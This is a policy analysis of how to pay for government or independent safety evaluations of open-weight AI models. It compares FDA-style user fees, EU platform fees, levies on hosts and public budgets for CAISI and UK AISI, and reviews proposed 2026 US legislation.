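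The evidence for that last step is weak. A 1998 survey of FDA reviewers by Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years (Lurie 2002, *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*). That is worrying, but reviewers and managers presumably disagreed before 1992 too, and the survey doesn't show that disagreement became more common. The Harvard and Michigan researchers also found no sign that the fees led the FDA to favour larger companies.

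Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators may be biased towards approval because people can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear, and because both companies and patient groups usually campaign for approval. A regulator funded entirely by public money would face the same pressure. An AI evaluator might too, since a blocked model would make the news at once, while a missed danger might stay hidden for months.

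Defenders of the fees reply that a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. An opening statement at a U.S. Congress (2002) hearing stressed that payment "in no way guarantees approval". This is a good answer to the charge that companies buy individual approvals, but a weaker one to the worry about renewal. Every five years the agency has to agree on its funding with the companies it regulates, which can influence its priorities even if no reviewer is corrupt.

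Another reply is that under public funding, companies could lobby the legislature instead. Ending user fees also wouldn't stop them from influencing a regulator by later paying its advisers or hiring its reviewers. Of 107 doctors who advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 later received payments from drug companies. A separate study found that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers in blood diseases and cancer went on to work or consult for the industry.

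User fees therefore make the FDA dependent on the industry and give companies a say in how it works. It is much less clear whether this has made the agency's decisions on individual drugs worse.

### Should the fees end?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in February 2025, made the capture argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024. He called for reform of PDUFA, complaining that the fees give drug companies power over the FDA's budget and keep out smaller firms. The draft renewal would still keep the fees until 2032.

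If the fees ended, Congress would have to multiply its contribution to drug review by about 4.5 to keep the same staff. Otherwise, the FDA could return to the long waits of the 1980s, which would hurt both companies and patients. Abolishing the fees would be easier to defend if Congress guaranteed the replacement money first.

Congress could instead keep the fees but exclude companies from the negotiations. The law could set the fee by a permanent formula, and Congress or an independent board could choose the goals. The FDA would still depend on the industry's money, but it would no longer need the industry's agreement every five years. Companies would probably resist, because they accepted the fees in 1992 in return for a promise of faster reviews.

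A new AI evaluator could start with either fees or deadlines, rather than both. In PDUFA the two reinforce each other, because the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its goals. Charging fees without promising a date would pay for staff and avoid a rush at the end, though developers might fairly ask what they were paying for. If the evaluator promised a date but used public money, it would not depend on developers for funding, but it could still rush. The 30-day limit in the June executive order follows this second approach.

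A deadline without enough staff looks like the worst choice, since evaluators would face the same pressure as drug reviewers but without the extra colleagues that PDUFA fees paid for. If legislators set a deadline, they could require testing to end a week or two before it, so evaluators have time to check their results.

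## How would developer fees work for models that are given away?

Fees could fund the evaluation of open-weight models, but a few large companies would have to pay most of them. A flat fee that Google or Alibaba would barely notice could equal most of a university group's yearly payroll. Developers abroad might refuse to pay, and the US could pressure them mainly through the American companies that host their models.

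### How open models differ from drugs

A drug company pays the FDA because approval lets it sell a product that nobody else may copy for some years. An open-weight developer gives its model away, and other companies can usually charge customers to use it without owing the developer anything. The developer may still gain indirectly by selling its own hosted version, drawing customers to its cloud service or building a reputation that attracts investors. Alibaba can do all of this, but a university group can do very little of it.

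This makes it hard to decide who should pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* describes the benefit principle, a rule of thumb that the people who benefit from a public service should pay for it. An evaluation benefits the developer, which can then publish, and the hosts, which get a model to sell. It also benefits the public, which gets some protection and a free model.

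The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government might charge drug companies less than the full cost of review, because new drugs can have wider social benefits. That argument applies at least as well to free models. But the same economic reasoning supports higher charges on activities that harm third parties, such as pollution. A government could set evaluation fees that way only if it knew in advance which models were harmful, and it needs the evaluation to learn that.

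A fee on open models would also have far fewer payers. The FDA spreads its yearly charges over about 2,800 drug products, while a mandate for open models might cover 20 developers. A drug company can stop paying by withdrawing its drug, but an open model stays in circulation even after its developer closes down, so a yearly fee for each published model could leave nobody to bill.

### Charging by release or by year

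The simplest fee is a charge for each release, which the developer pays when it submits the model. The evaluator's income would then rise with its workload. The fee would discourage small and experimental models most, because they cost as much to submit as a flagship model and bring their developer less. Developers could avoid the fee by calling a new model an update, or by publishing several models together if the law counts a family as one release. A company could also pass its weights to another group, which would retrain them slightly and publish them as a derivative.

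Under a yearly fee, every developer that publishes covered models would pay the same amount. This would give the evaluator a steadier income, and developers would pay nothing extra to publish another model. But it would discourage newcomers, because a developer with one model would pay as much as a developer with ten. Developers could also save money by publishing everything in one year and nothing in the next. The law could prevent this by charging anyone who had published a covered model in the past three years, though a group that published only once would then pay three times.

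New York will start charging fees to developers, rather than for each release, on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must share the cost of the state office that administers the act if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they can't deploy a frontier model in the state without paying. The section calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether these are equal or depend on size.

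The New York office will collect reports but not test models, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Its costs should therefore be much lower than an evaluator's. The revenue threshold is still useful because the developers who pay don't have to be the same ones whose models are evaluated. A mandate could require that DeepSeek's models be tested for dangerous capabilities, with fees charged only to companies above a certain size.

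### Charging by computation or revenue

Under a fee based on training computation, the developers of the largest models, who usually have the most money, would pay the most. Large models also cost more to run and retrain during testing, although the staff time may hardly change. The fee would discourage big training runs and reward efficient ones. However, an efficient model like R1 can be more dangerous than a wasteful one and take just as long to evaluate, so the fee could be too low for some models that need careful testing. A developer could also avoid part of the fee by understating how many tokens it used, or by training its model on the answers of another model whose computation somebody else had paid for.

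If the fee were based on revenue, Alibaba, Google, Meta and Nvidia would pay almost all of the total and a university would pay nothing. The fee would be too small a share of a company's income to discourage many releases. However, it would have little to do with how much work the evaluator did. Nvidia's fee, for example, would depend mainly on how many chips it sold. A company could also avoid the fee by moving its open-model team into a foundation with no revenue. New York's rule on affiliates would cover a foundation the company controlled, but not an independent one that depended on the company's donations.

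### Charging the hosts

A levy on cloud and hosting companies would collect money from the businesses that earn it by running open models for customers, including large cloud providers and smaller inference platforms. Hugging Face is a less obvious payer because free downloads bring in little income. If hosts earned $5 billion a year from running open models, which is an assumed figure, a 1% levy would raise $50 million a year.

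The levy has an important advantage over the other fees, because it doesn't depend on where the developer is or whether it cooperates. A US host would pay the same percentage for running a Qwen model as for a Llama model. Universities could publish models without paying the levy, and most of the money would come from hosting the few models that people use heavily.

Hosts would probably pass the cost on to customers. Some customers would then avoid the levy by running the model on their own machines or using a host in another country. At 1% few would do this, but a levy on open models alone would still make them slightly more expensive than closed ones. Lawmakers could prevent this by charging the levy on all hosted models, open and closed. The rate could then be much lower, but developers of closed models would be paying to evaluate their competitors' products.

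### An illustration: $50 million and 60 releases

Suppose an evaluator needs $50 million a year to test 60 releases from 20 developers. This illustrative budget is towards the low end of the likely cost of fully evaluating all 60 models, which is $36 million to $180 million on the earlier estimates.

If developers paid by release, each release would cost $50 million ÷ 60, or about $833,000. A split like PDUFA's would raise 20% of the money from applications and 80% from yearly fees:

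application fee = $10 million ÷ 60 = about $167,000

yearly fee = $40 million ÷ 20 = $2 million

A developer with three releases a year pays $2.5 million whether fees are charged per release or split according to PDUFA's formula. A developer with one release pays $833,000 under per-release fees and $2.17 million under the split, while a developer with ten pays $8.3 million and $3.7 million respectively. PDUFA's formula would therefore favour a prolific publisher like the Qwen team and penalise a laboratory that publishes one model a year.

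The split protects the evaluator's budget much better. If developers published only 40 models, charging by release would bring in $33 million, and the split would bring in almost $47 million.

The next table adds fees based on computation and revenue. It assumes that five of the 60 models took 10²⁶ operations to train, 15 took 10²⁵ and 40 took 10²⁴, and that the 20 developers and their affiliates have combined revenue of $1 trillion. The start-up has revenue of $200 million and the large company has $100 billion.

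| Basis of the fee | University group with one 10²⁴ model | Start-up with three 10²⁵ models | Large company with two 10²⁶ models and eight 10²⁴ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release | $833,000 | $2.5 million | $8.3 million |
| PDUFA-style split | $2.17 million | $2.5 million | $3.7 million |
| Training computation | $72,000 | $2.2 million | $15.1 million |
| Revenue | Nothing | $10,000 | $5 million |

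The burden of these fees depends on what the model cost to make. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the computing for DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $7 million. A fee of $833,000 would add 12% to that, and the $2.17 million bill for a single release under the split would add almost a third. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, computing would cost about $208 million, and the same two bills would add 0.4% and 1%. These comparisons leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the fees would be a smaller share of a company's total spending.

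If a university group's ten researchers each cost $5,000 a week, the rate assumed for evaluators, its payroll is $2.6 million a year. Releasing one model would cost the group 32% of that payroll under the release fee and 83% under the split. Few groups could pay either amount, so without a waiver most would stop publishing covered models or keep their models just below the threshold.

### Who pays when some developers don't

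Suppose eight of the 20 developers are universities, non-profits and very small companies, with one release each, and the law exempts them from all fees. The evaluator still has to test their eight models, so its costs don't fall.

Under the release fee, the other 52 releases would have to cover the whole $50 million, raising the charge per release by 15% to about $962,000. Under the split, the waiver would leave a $17.3 million gap. To fill it, the remaining 12 developers would each pay a yearly fee of $3.3 million instead of $2 million, and about $192,000 per release instead of $167,000. Their average total bill would rise by 53%. In drug review, the equivalent rise in the yearly fee is about 5.5%.

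Charging smaller developers lower rates is a milder alternative. The FDA charges generic-drug companies a yearly fee based on the size of their operation. For fiscal year 2027, RAPS lists $1.93 million for a large one, 40% of that for a medium one and 10% for a small one. If six of the 20 AI developers were large, six medium and eight small, the same ratios would change the $2 million yearly fee to about $4.3 million for a large developer, $1.7 million for a medium one and $435,000 for a small one. Even the lowest fee would be a sixth of the university group's payroll, before any application fee.

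Congress could instead appropriate $17.3 million to fill the gap, which would let the eight small developers publish for free without raising anyone else's fees. This subsidy has a reasonable economic basis, since free models from universities benefit many people who would never pay for them. But the evaluator would depend on Congress for about a third of its budget, and a cut would force it to raise fees or test less.

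A waiver also needs a careful definition. ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, recommended in 2023 that agencies consider whether waivers and reduced rates are justified when they set fees. A blanket waiver for non-profits would give companies a reason to release their models through non-profits. New York exempts the state's accredited universities only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. An evaluation fee rule could similarly exempt a release only if no company had paid for most of the model's training or had the right to sell the model.

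### Collecting from Alibaba and DeepSeek

The US already charges foreign companies for regulation. The FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists separate fees for domestic and foreign factories, with foreign factories paying $15,000 more in each category. In fiscal year 2027, a foreign factory that makes finished drugs owes $245,033, about 6.5% more than a domestic one. For factories that make active ingredients, the surcharge is 38%.

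Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's GDUFA IV commitment letter supports onshoring of generic drug manufacturing* reports that the FDA wants to raise the surcharge to $25,000 starting in fiscal year 2028. The increase is partly meant to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Companies opposed it and warned that it might drive some of them out of the US generic market, according to RAPS's *GDUFA IV commitment letter outlines key changes to program*.

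There is little reason to copy the surcharge for AI. Inspecting a distant factory involves travel, but an evaluator can receive weights from Hangzhou as easily as from California. Charging Chinese developers more would look like a tariff and give them another reason not to submit their models.

The basic fee is also harder to collect, because the government can stop a drug shipment at the border but model weights arrive as a download. A fee is easiest to enforce against a foreign developer that does other business in the US, such as Alibaba, which would not want to lose its cloud business there. A developer that only publishes weights may have no American office, bank account or customers.

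The EU has had some success collecting fees from companies that do have a local business. It charges very large online platforms a yearly fee for their own supervision, and every provider had paid its 2025 bill by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The platforms include TikTok, which has its main EU establishment in Dublin, and AliExpress, which belongs to Alibaba. These companies need European users to make money, so the regulator has strong leverage over them.

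For a developer without such a business, the US would have to act through hosts. It could forbid American companies to distribute or run a covered model until the developer had submitted it for evaluation and paid the fee. This would cover Hugging Face, the big American clouds and most US businesses that use open models through a hosting company. New York's law could apply to open weights in a similar way, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. But the law requires the developer to pay and creates no separate charge for hosts.

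The developer could then publish the weights elsewhere, for example on Alibaba's ModelScope site or through file-sharing networks. People in the US could still get the model, including those who intended to misuse it, but legitimate companies would lose access. The evaluator would get the weights at the same time as everyone else, too late to test them before publication.

The $2.5 million fee may not decide whether a Chinese company cooperates, since handing unpublished weights to a US agency is probably a much bigger concern. But the fee makes cooperation less attractive just when the evaluator needs it. A law could waive the fee for any foreign developer that submitted its weights early, but American companies would then object, with some justification, that they were paying for their Chinese competitors' reviews. A levy on hosts avoids that complaint, because hosts would pay for Chinese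 and American models alike.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's platform fee is a close precedent for developer fees because it charges a regulator's costs to a small group of technology companies. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimates the following year's supervision costs and divides them among very large platforms and search engines. Each service's share depends on its average monthly users in the EU and how many days of the year the rules applied to it.

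No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net profit, so a company with a profit of €1 billion pays at most €500,000, and one with a loss pays nothing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) uses the whole group's profit where the group publishes combined accounts. Companies below the limit cover whatever the others don't pay. Meta and TikTok complained that the formula burdens profitable firms and exempts loss-making rivals with many users, as Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports.

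That complaint would be even stronger in AI, where a company can publish leading models while losing heavily. To raise $50 million under the same limit, the paying developers would need combined profits of at least $100 billion. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia together earn more than that. If they stopped publishing open weights, the remaining developers might all reach the limit before their fees covered the evaluator's costs.

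In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million for 24 designated services, an average of about €2.3 million each. The total is similar to the illustrative AI budget. The Commission had expected supervision to cost €58.2 million that year but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. About 138 full-time-equivalent staff worked on the tasks that the fee covers. The Commission will count the €15.7 million surplus towards its 2027 costs, so the platforms will eventually benefit.

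The platforms have fought the fee in court. On 10 September 2025, the General Court of the European Union annulled the Commission's decision setting TikTok's fee for 2023 (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025), and it did the same for Meta. The court objected to how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users. The Commission had relied on estimates from two outside data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and had attached its method to each company's bill.

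The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method, because the companies counted their users differently. But the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. That type of EU regulation requires consultation with national experts, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to it.

TikTok did not get its money back. The General Court of the European Union found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without the means to supervise platforms. It therefore kept the annulled decision in effect until the Commission fixed the method, but for no more than 12 months after the judgment became final. The Commission appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*,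 which covers Meta's case.

By the end of March 2026, the Commission listed 11 pending cases about the fee, including challenges from Google, Amazon and Zalando. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newest cases dispute the use of group-wide profits and the way the Commission counts users. The fees are small for such companies. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Large AI developers might well sue over a $5 million evaluation fee too.

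A fee based on how many people use an open model would be easier to challenge than one based on how many people use a platform. A platform's operator knows roughly how many people log in, but nobody knows how many use an open model, because one download may serve a million customers and automated systems may download the same file thousands of times. A fee based on the number of releases would be cruder but much easier to defend, provided the law defines a release.

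### When does a US fee become a tax?

A fee pays for a service or benefit that the payer receives, while a tax rests on the government's power to compel payment. The distinction is not always clear. Nobody has to buy a passport, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but people can't fly abroad without one. An evaluation charge would be similar, since a developer could avoid it only by not publishing the model.

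In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that, under the general US law on fees, an agency could charge cable-television companies yearly fees for the value they received, but not for benefits to the public. Charging them for public benefits would have been a tax, which Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to impose. The Commerce Department's testing centre would face the same difficulty if it tried to introduce an evaluation fee without a new law, because most of the benefit of catching a dangerous model goes to the public.

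Congress has much more freedom to impose charges. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld yearly charges on pipeline operators to fund a federal safety programme. It held that Congress could authorise such charges, whether they were fees or taxes, if it did so clearly and gave the agency enough guidance. A law could therefore set a fee for developers or even a levy on hosts. The levy looks more like a tax, because hosts would pay for reviews they had not requested. If it were a tax, the bill would have to start in the House of Representatives.

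The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024), whose author also wrote an official study, notes that several constitutional questions about these fees are still open. The safest law would state who pays, what the money may fund and how the agency calculates each bill. This would also avoid the European Commission's mistake.

Congress must also decide whether the agency can spend the fees directly. If it classifies them as "offsetting collections", they go into the agency's spending account, and the agency can generally use them without further approval. If it classifies them as "offsetting receipts", the agency usually needs an appropriation before it can spend them. Without one, a developer could pay for an evaluation while the money sat in the Treasury and the agency had no budget to hire staff.

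The first arrangement is better for keeping a queue short, but it weakens Congress's control over spending, and some members have tried to end it. H.R. 850, a bill from the 2017–2018 Congress, would have sent most federal fees to the Treasury's general fund. The FDA has a compromise in which it keeps its drug fees but needs permission each year to spend them.

### Pooled funds and the clearinghouse plan

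Paying a government agency by formula at least prevents a developer from choosing its evaluator. Private evaluation is more vulnerable because a company can hire an evaluator it expects to be lenient and drop one that isn't. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this to the auditing of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

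Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set standards for evaluators and rotate those that had worked with one company for too long.

Five such companies would raise $50–250 million, enough for the illustrative programme and possibly several like it. But capital spending is an awkward basis for charging open-weight developers. A company that builds data centres would pay a lot, while one that rents all its chips might pay almost nothing, even if their models were equally dangerous. The plan is also voluntary. Companies that mostly sell closed models would supply most of the money, and they might not want to spend it on evaluating competitors' free models.

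In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar system with a larger role for government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise that federal agencies can bring to this work, so private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight.

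Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan, because an auditor would no longer lose work by giving a developer bad news. The opt-in fee suits a voluntary scheme and makes a legal challenge less likely, since nobody has to pay, but it would be a poor way to finance a mandate. If only ten of the 20 developers in the illustration joined, they would pay an average of $5 million each instead of $2.5 million, which would encourage more of them to leave. A mandate could keep the clearinghouse and make the fee compulsory.

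A pool doesn't remove the industry's influence completely. Companies that supply most of the money could still lobby over the size of the pool, as drug companies do when PDUFA comes up for renewal. The clearinghouse might also have few auditors to choose from. If only two laboratories could do the biology tests and one already worked for a rival of the developer, the assignment wouldn't really be neutral. The fee would therefore have to be large enough from the start to help pay for training new evaluators.

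## How have public budgets paid for AI evaluation, and what would new bills add?

The US government gives its AI testing centre, CAISI, $10 million a year, enough for only a handful of full evaluations of open-weight models. The UK spends about eight times as much on UK AISI. In June 2026 two members of Congress drafted a bill that would have authorised $100 million a year for the US centre, but the version they introduced in July did not include that sum.

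### Budgets and output

CAISSI has about $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which would therefore have roughly $80 million. At $5,000 per person per week, the rate assumed for evaluators, CAISSI's budget would pay for 38 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI's 200 people would cost $52 million at that rate, leaving $28 million for computing, outside experts and research. Computing for a full evaluation could cost up to $2 million, and five evaluations at that price would use up CAISSI's whole budget.

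By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. FedScoop dates the centre's creation to late 2024, which would make the rate about 27 a year. If testing had used the whole budget, each evaluation would have cost about $370,000, which is between the estimates for a light evaluation and a full one. The actual cost is probably lower, because the centre also spends money on writing guidelines and working with outside researchers.

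UK AISI also does much more than test models before release, so counting the models it tests would understate its output. The best public sign of what its larger budget buys is that OpenAI and Anthropic credited it for its work on their summer models.

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while developers do the testing themselves. The European Commission's supervision of large online platforms is a better guide to what a European evaluator might cost. That supervision cost about €309,000 per full-time employee in 2025. At that rate, an evaluator with 70 people would cost about €22 million a year, and one with 30 about €9 million. AI testing would probably cost more per person because it needs more computing.

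The next table compares the likely cost of three mandates with the American and British budgets and the $100 million in the June draft. Each cost includes enough spare teams to keep the average wait under two weeks, plus $5 million a year for developing tests. The percentages assume that the evaluator spends its whole budget on the mandate.

| Mandate | Yearly cost | CAISSI ($10 million) | UK AISI (about $80 million) | June draft ($100 million) |
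|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 full evaluations | $13–37 million | 27–76% | All | All |
| 50 releases screened, 10 fully evaluated | $16–44 million | 23–62% | All | All |
| 50 full evaluations | $38–158 million | 6–26% | At least half | At least 63% |

CAISI can't afford even the narrowest of these mandates. If it spent $5 million on developing tests, the other $5 million would buy between one and eight full evaluations, or 30 to 71 light ones. UK AISI could afford the first two mandates, and its technical staff of about 100 could form 20 teams, more than the 14 needed for 50 full evaluations. But it would have to drop most of its present work, including testing closed models.

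### The case for public money

Most people protected by an evaluation will never download the model. If testers stop the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon, everyone the weapon could have harmed is safer, but nobody can charge them for that protection. Economists usually recommend funding such services through taxes, because each person would otherwise wait for somebody else to pay. A $50 million programme would cost about 15 cents a year for each US resident.

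Public funding also avoids most of the problems with charging developers for evaluations of free models. A university group could publish a model without first raising $833,000, and the law would need no waivers, revenue thresholds or user counts for companies to dispute in court. DeepSeek might still refuse to hand over its weights, but it couldn't object to a fee.

A public budget can also pay for work that no developer requests. Some models will appear online without being submitted for evaluation, because the developer ignored the law or somebody leaked the weights. An evaluator that relied on application fees would earn nothing from testing these models, although they may be the ones the government most needs to understand.

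Finally, a publicly funded evaluator doesn't have to negotiate its budget with the companies it tests. US car safety works this way. ABC News describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the results with the public and sets national standards. Carmakers still lobby the agency and Congress, but they don't bargain over the size of the testing budget every five years. The comparison is limited because developers can't recall released model weights the way carmakers can recall a car after a bad crash test.

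### Budgets that lag behind the work

US agencies usually start planning a budget about 18 months before the financial year begins. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. An evaluator would have to guess how long its test tasks should be and what they would cost for models that don't exist yet.

How much this matters depends on how fast costs grow. Suppose the work costs $50 million in 2027. If costs grow 10% a year, about as fast as the number of launches has grown recently, the work would cost $60.5 million in 2029, well within a flat budget of $100 million. If they grow 50% a year, it would cost $112.5 million, more than that budget. Longer tasks make faster growth plausible, though automation could offset some of it.

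Fees also lag behind workload, because the FDA sets its rates once a year from forecasts. But when its workload grows, the FDA can use a formula Congress has already approved to raise the total it collects in fees. A publicly funded evaluator has to persuade Congress to approve each increase, and it competes with every other agency for the money.

Government shutdowns are a more sudden problem. If 14 teams handle 50 full evaluations a year, a six-week shutdown, about as long as the one in autumn 2025, would add 69 team-weeks to the backlog. The teams' combined spare time equals that of about 2.5 full teams, so they would need 28 weeks to catch up. Depending on the law, developers would wait through the shutdown and much of the following year, or some open weights would be released untested.

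A legislature can reduce this risk by letting the evaluator carry unspent money from one year to the next, or by classifying its evaluators as staff who keep working during a shutdown because their work protects life. Either would be cheaper than keeping enough extra teams to recover quickly.

### Does public money make an evaluator independent?

CAISSI is a useful test of public funding because developers pay it no fees for evaluating their models. It stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer ABC News' specific questions about the centre, but said that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

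Critics told ABC News that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should carry out this kind of policy. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

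Public money hasn't kept CAISI independent of politics, and user fees probably wouldn't have either. The administration can dismiss a director or stop a publication no matter who pays the staff, and company fees did not protect the FDA from layoffs in 2025. CAISI is especially vulnerable because, as FedScoop reported, Congress has never formally authorised it. A Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025 without a new law, and no statute sets its duties or requires it to publish.

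Some people argue that the new arrangement, which has the centre working closer to the president, could make it more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible, since the president proposes the budget and a small unit inside the Commerce Department is easy to overlook. But it is too early to tell, because the arrangement was still new in November, when the centre had $10 million a year. Any increase that depended on the president's favour could also disappear if the centre lost that favour.

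OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a competent evaluator and also prefer that taxpayers pay for it. Companies can therefore influence a publicly funded evaluator's budget by lobbying, but they would have more power if they supplied the money and could withhold it.

Open-weight models also create a political problem because many of the leading ones are Chinese. An administration that wants American models to win customers abroad would welcome harsh findings about DeepSeek and mild ones about Meta. Those findings could be correct, but people would have more reason to believe them if the evaluator had to run the same tests on every covered model and publish its methods in advance, and if its director had a fixed term.

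### The Great American AI Act draft

The largest specific sum so far is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June, and the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

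The draft would give the centre, then still called CAISI, a basis in law for the first time. It would authorise $100 million a year, ten times the present budget, for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law each year, and it could grant less. Fiscal year 2027 has already begun. Any money the centre received would not expire, which would help in a shutdown.

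The money would have to cover 27 listed duties. Some involve testing American models and those of foreign competitors. Others have little to do with testing, such as studying the supply chain for computer chips, finding ways for the government to use AI against fraud, and listing occupations that need more training. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office groups the main work into voluntary security guidelines, evaluation and monitoring, tools for detecting synthetic content, and the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs). If each of those four got a quarter of the money, evaluation would have $25 million, which is about the middle of the range for ten full evaluations a year and towards the low end of the range for the screening plan.

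However, the draft does not require government testing. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to audit and assess their safeguards and compliance twice a year, but they would not have to wait for CAISI before releasing a model. If Congress added a requirement to test every covered open-weight release, it would need to reserve part of the $100 million for that testing, or other duties could use up the money.

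#### Fees and special pay

The centre's director could also charge fees to IVOs and to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The fees would go into a separate account, and the director could spend them without the yearly permission from Congress that the FDA needs to spend its fees.

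The clause would let fees recover the centre's costs under three sections of the bill, but it would not require the director to subtract public funding from those costs first. A director could charge companies for work that taxpayers had already funded, or Congress could cut the appropriation and expect fees to replace it. Unlike PDUFA, the draft sets no minimum for public spending. It also leaves the fee formula to the director, who would have to propose it publicly and take comments. That could take many months, and companies might then challenge the formula in court.

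The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice-president's official salary, a little under $300,000. That is about 50% more than CAISSI's top advertised salary, but less than an AI company pays many new PhDs. A separate clause would remove the 15-person limit on experts that NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, can hire under a similar power.

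All of this would end three years after the bill became law. The centre would have 60 days to open and three more months to appoint a director, so it might have only two and a half years at full strength. People considering a move from industry would know that the job, the special pay and the fees could all expire together. PDUFA's five-year cycle gives the FDA more time between renewals, and the FDA has other legal authority that doesn't expire with the fees.

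### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before two House committees. The bill would give most of the oversight work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to CAISI. The July text does not authorise money for the new office or grant any special power to hire or pay experts.

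The U.S. House of Representatives text includes one fee for government work. Large developers would have to register each year and pay enough to cover the cost of running the register. A developer that failed to register or paid late would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Because the register would list perhaps a dozen companies and cost very little to run, the fee would pay for almost none of the office's other duties.

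Within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for developers' safety frameworks, decide how to license IVOs, define what counts as a major change to a model and set up confidential channels for reporting incidents. Ten large developers would then normally send 40 summaries a year of the risks from models they use internally. If five of them were very large, their IVOs would add at least ten assessments. The office would also have to review every incident developers reported. Even ten staff would cost $2.6 million a year, and the registration fee could not pay for them.

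Developers would pay auditors and IVOs for nearly all the outside scrutiny. A developer and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. These rules would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose its examiner. A pooled fund or neutral assignment would prevent that.

The bill also allows for a shortage of evaluators. A very large developer would not have to hire an IVO until the government had licensed one with room to take the work, and it would then have a year to do so. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. This condition avoids punishing companies for a shortage they didn't cause, but if nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin and the bill would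 produce no IVO assessments.

Congress's watchdog, GAO, would report every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the industry. These reports would give legislators early warning of a backlog, though they would not provide money to fix it.

The bill's largest gap for open-weight models is in its coverage of small developers. The IVO requirement would probably not apply to companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, and the Under Secretary would have no duty or budget to test their releases.

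### The December bills

Three more proposals were before Congress in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. If IVOs work as the July version proposed, developers would pay for the assessments, and the government would need money for licensing, writing rules and decisions to block a model. The power to block makes a properly funded office more important, because a company facing such an order would probably challenge the evidence, and the government would need its own experts to defend it.

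Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would go further by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. IVOs would again do the testing. If officials took an average of one team-week to check each of 50 submissions, the regulator would need two teams to avoid a long queue, at a cost of $2.6 million a year.

The IVOs' work would cost far more, at $30–150 million for fifty full evaluations, and developers would presumably pay for it. For a small developer, this would work like a user fee with no fixed rate. A university group might pay between $600,000 and $3 million per evaluation, potentially much more than the $833,000 release fee in the earlier illustration. A law that required approval for small developers' open models would therefore need to subsidize their evaluations, or few of those developers could afford to publish.

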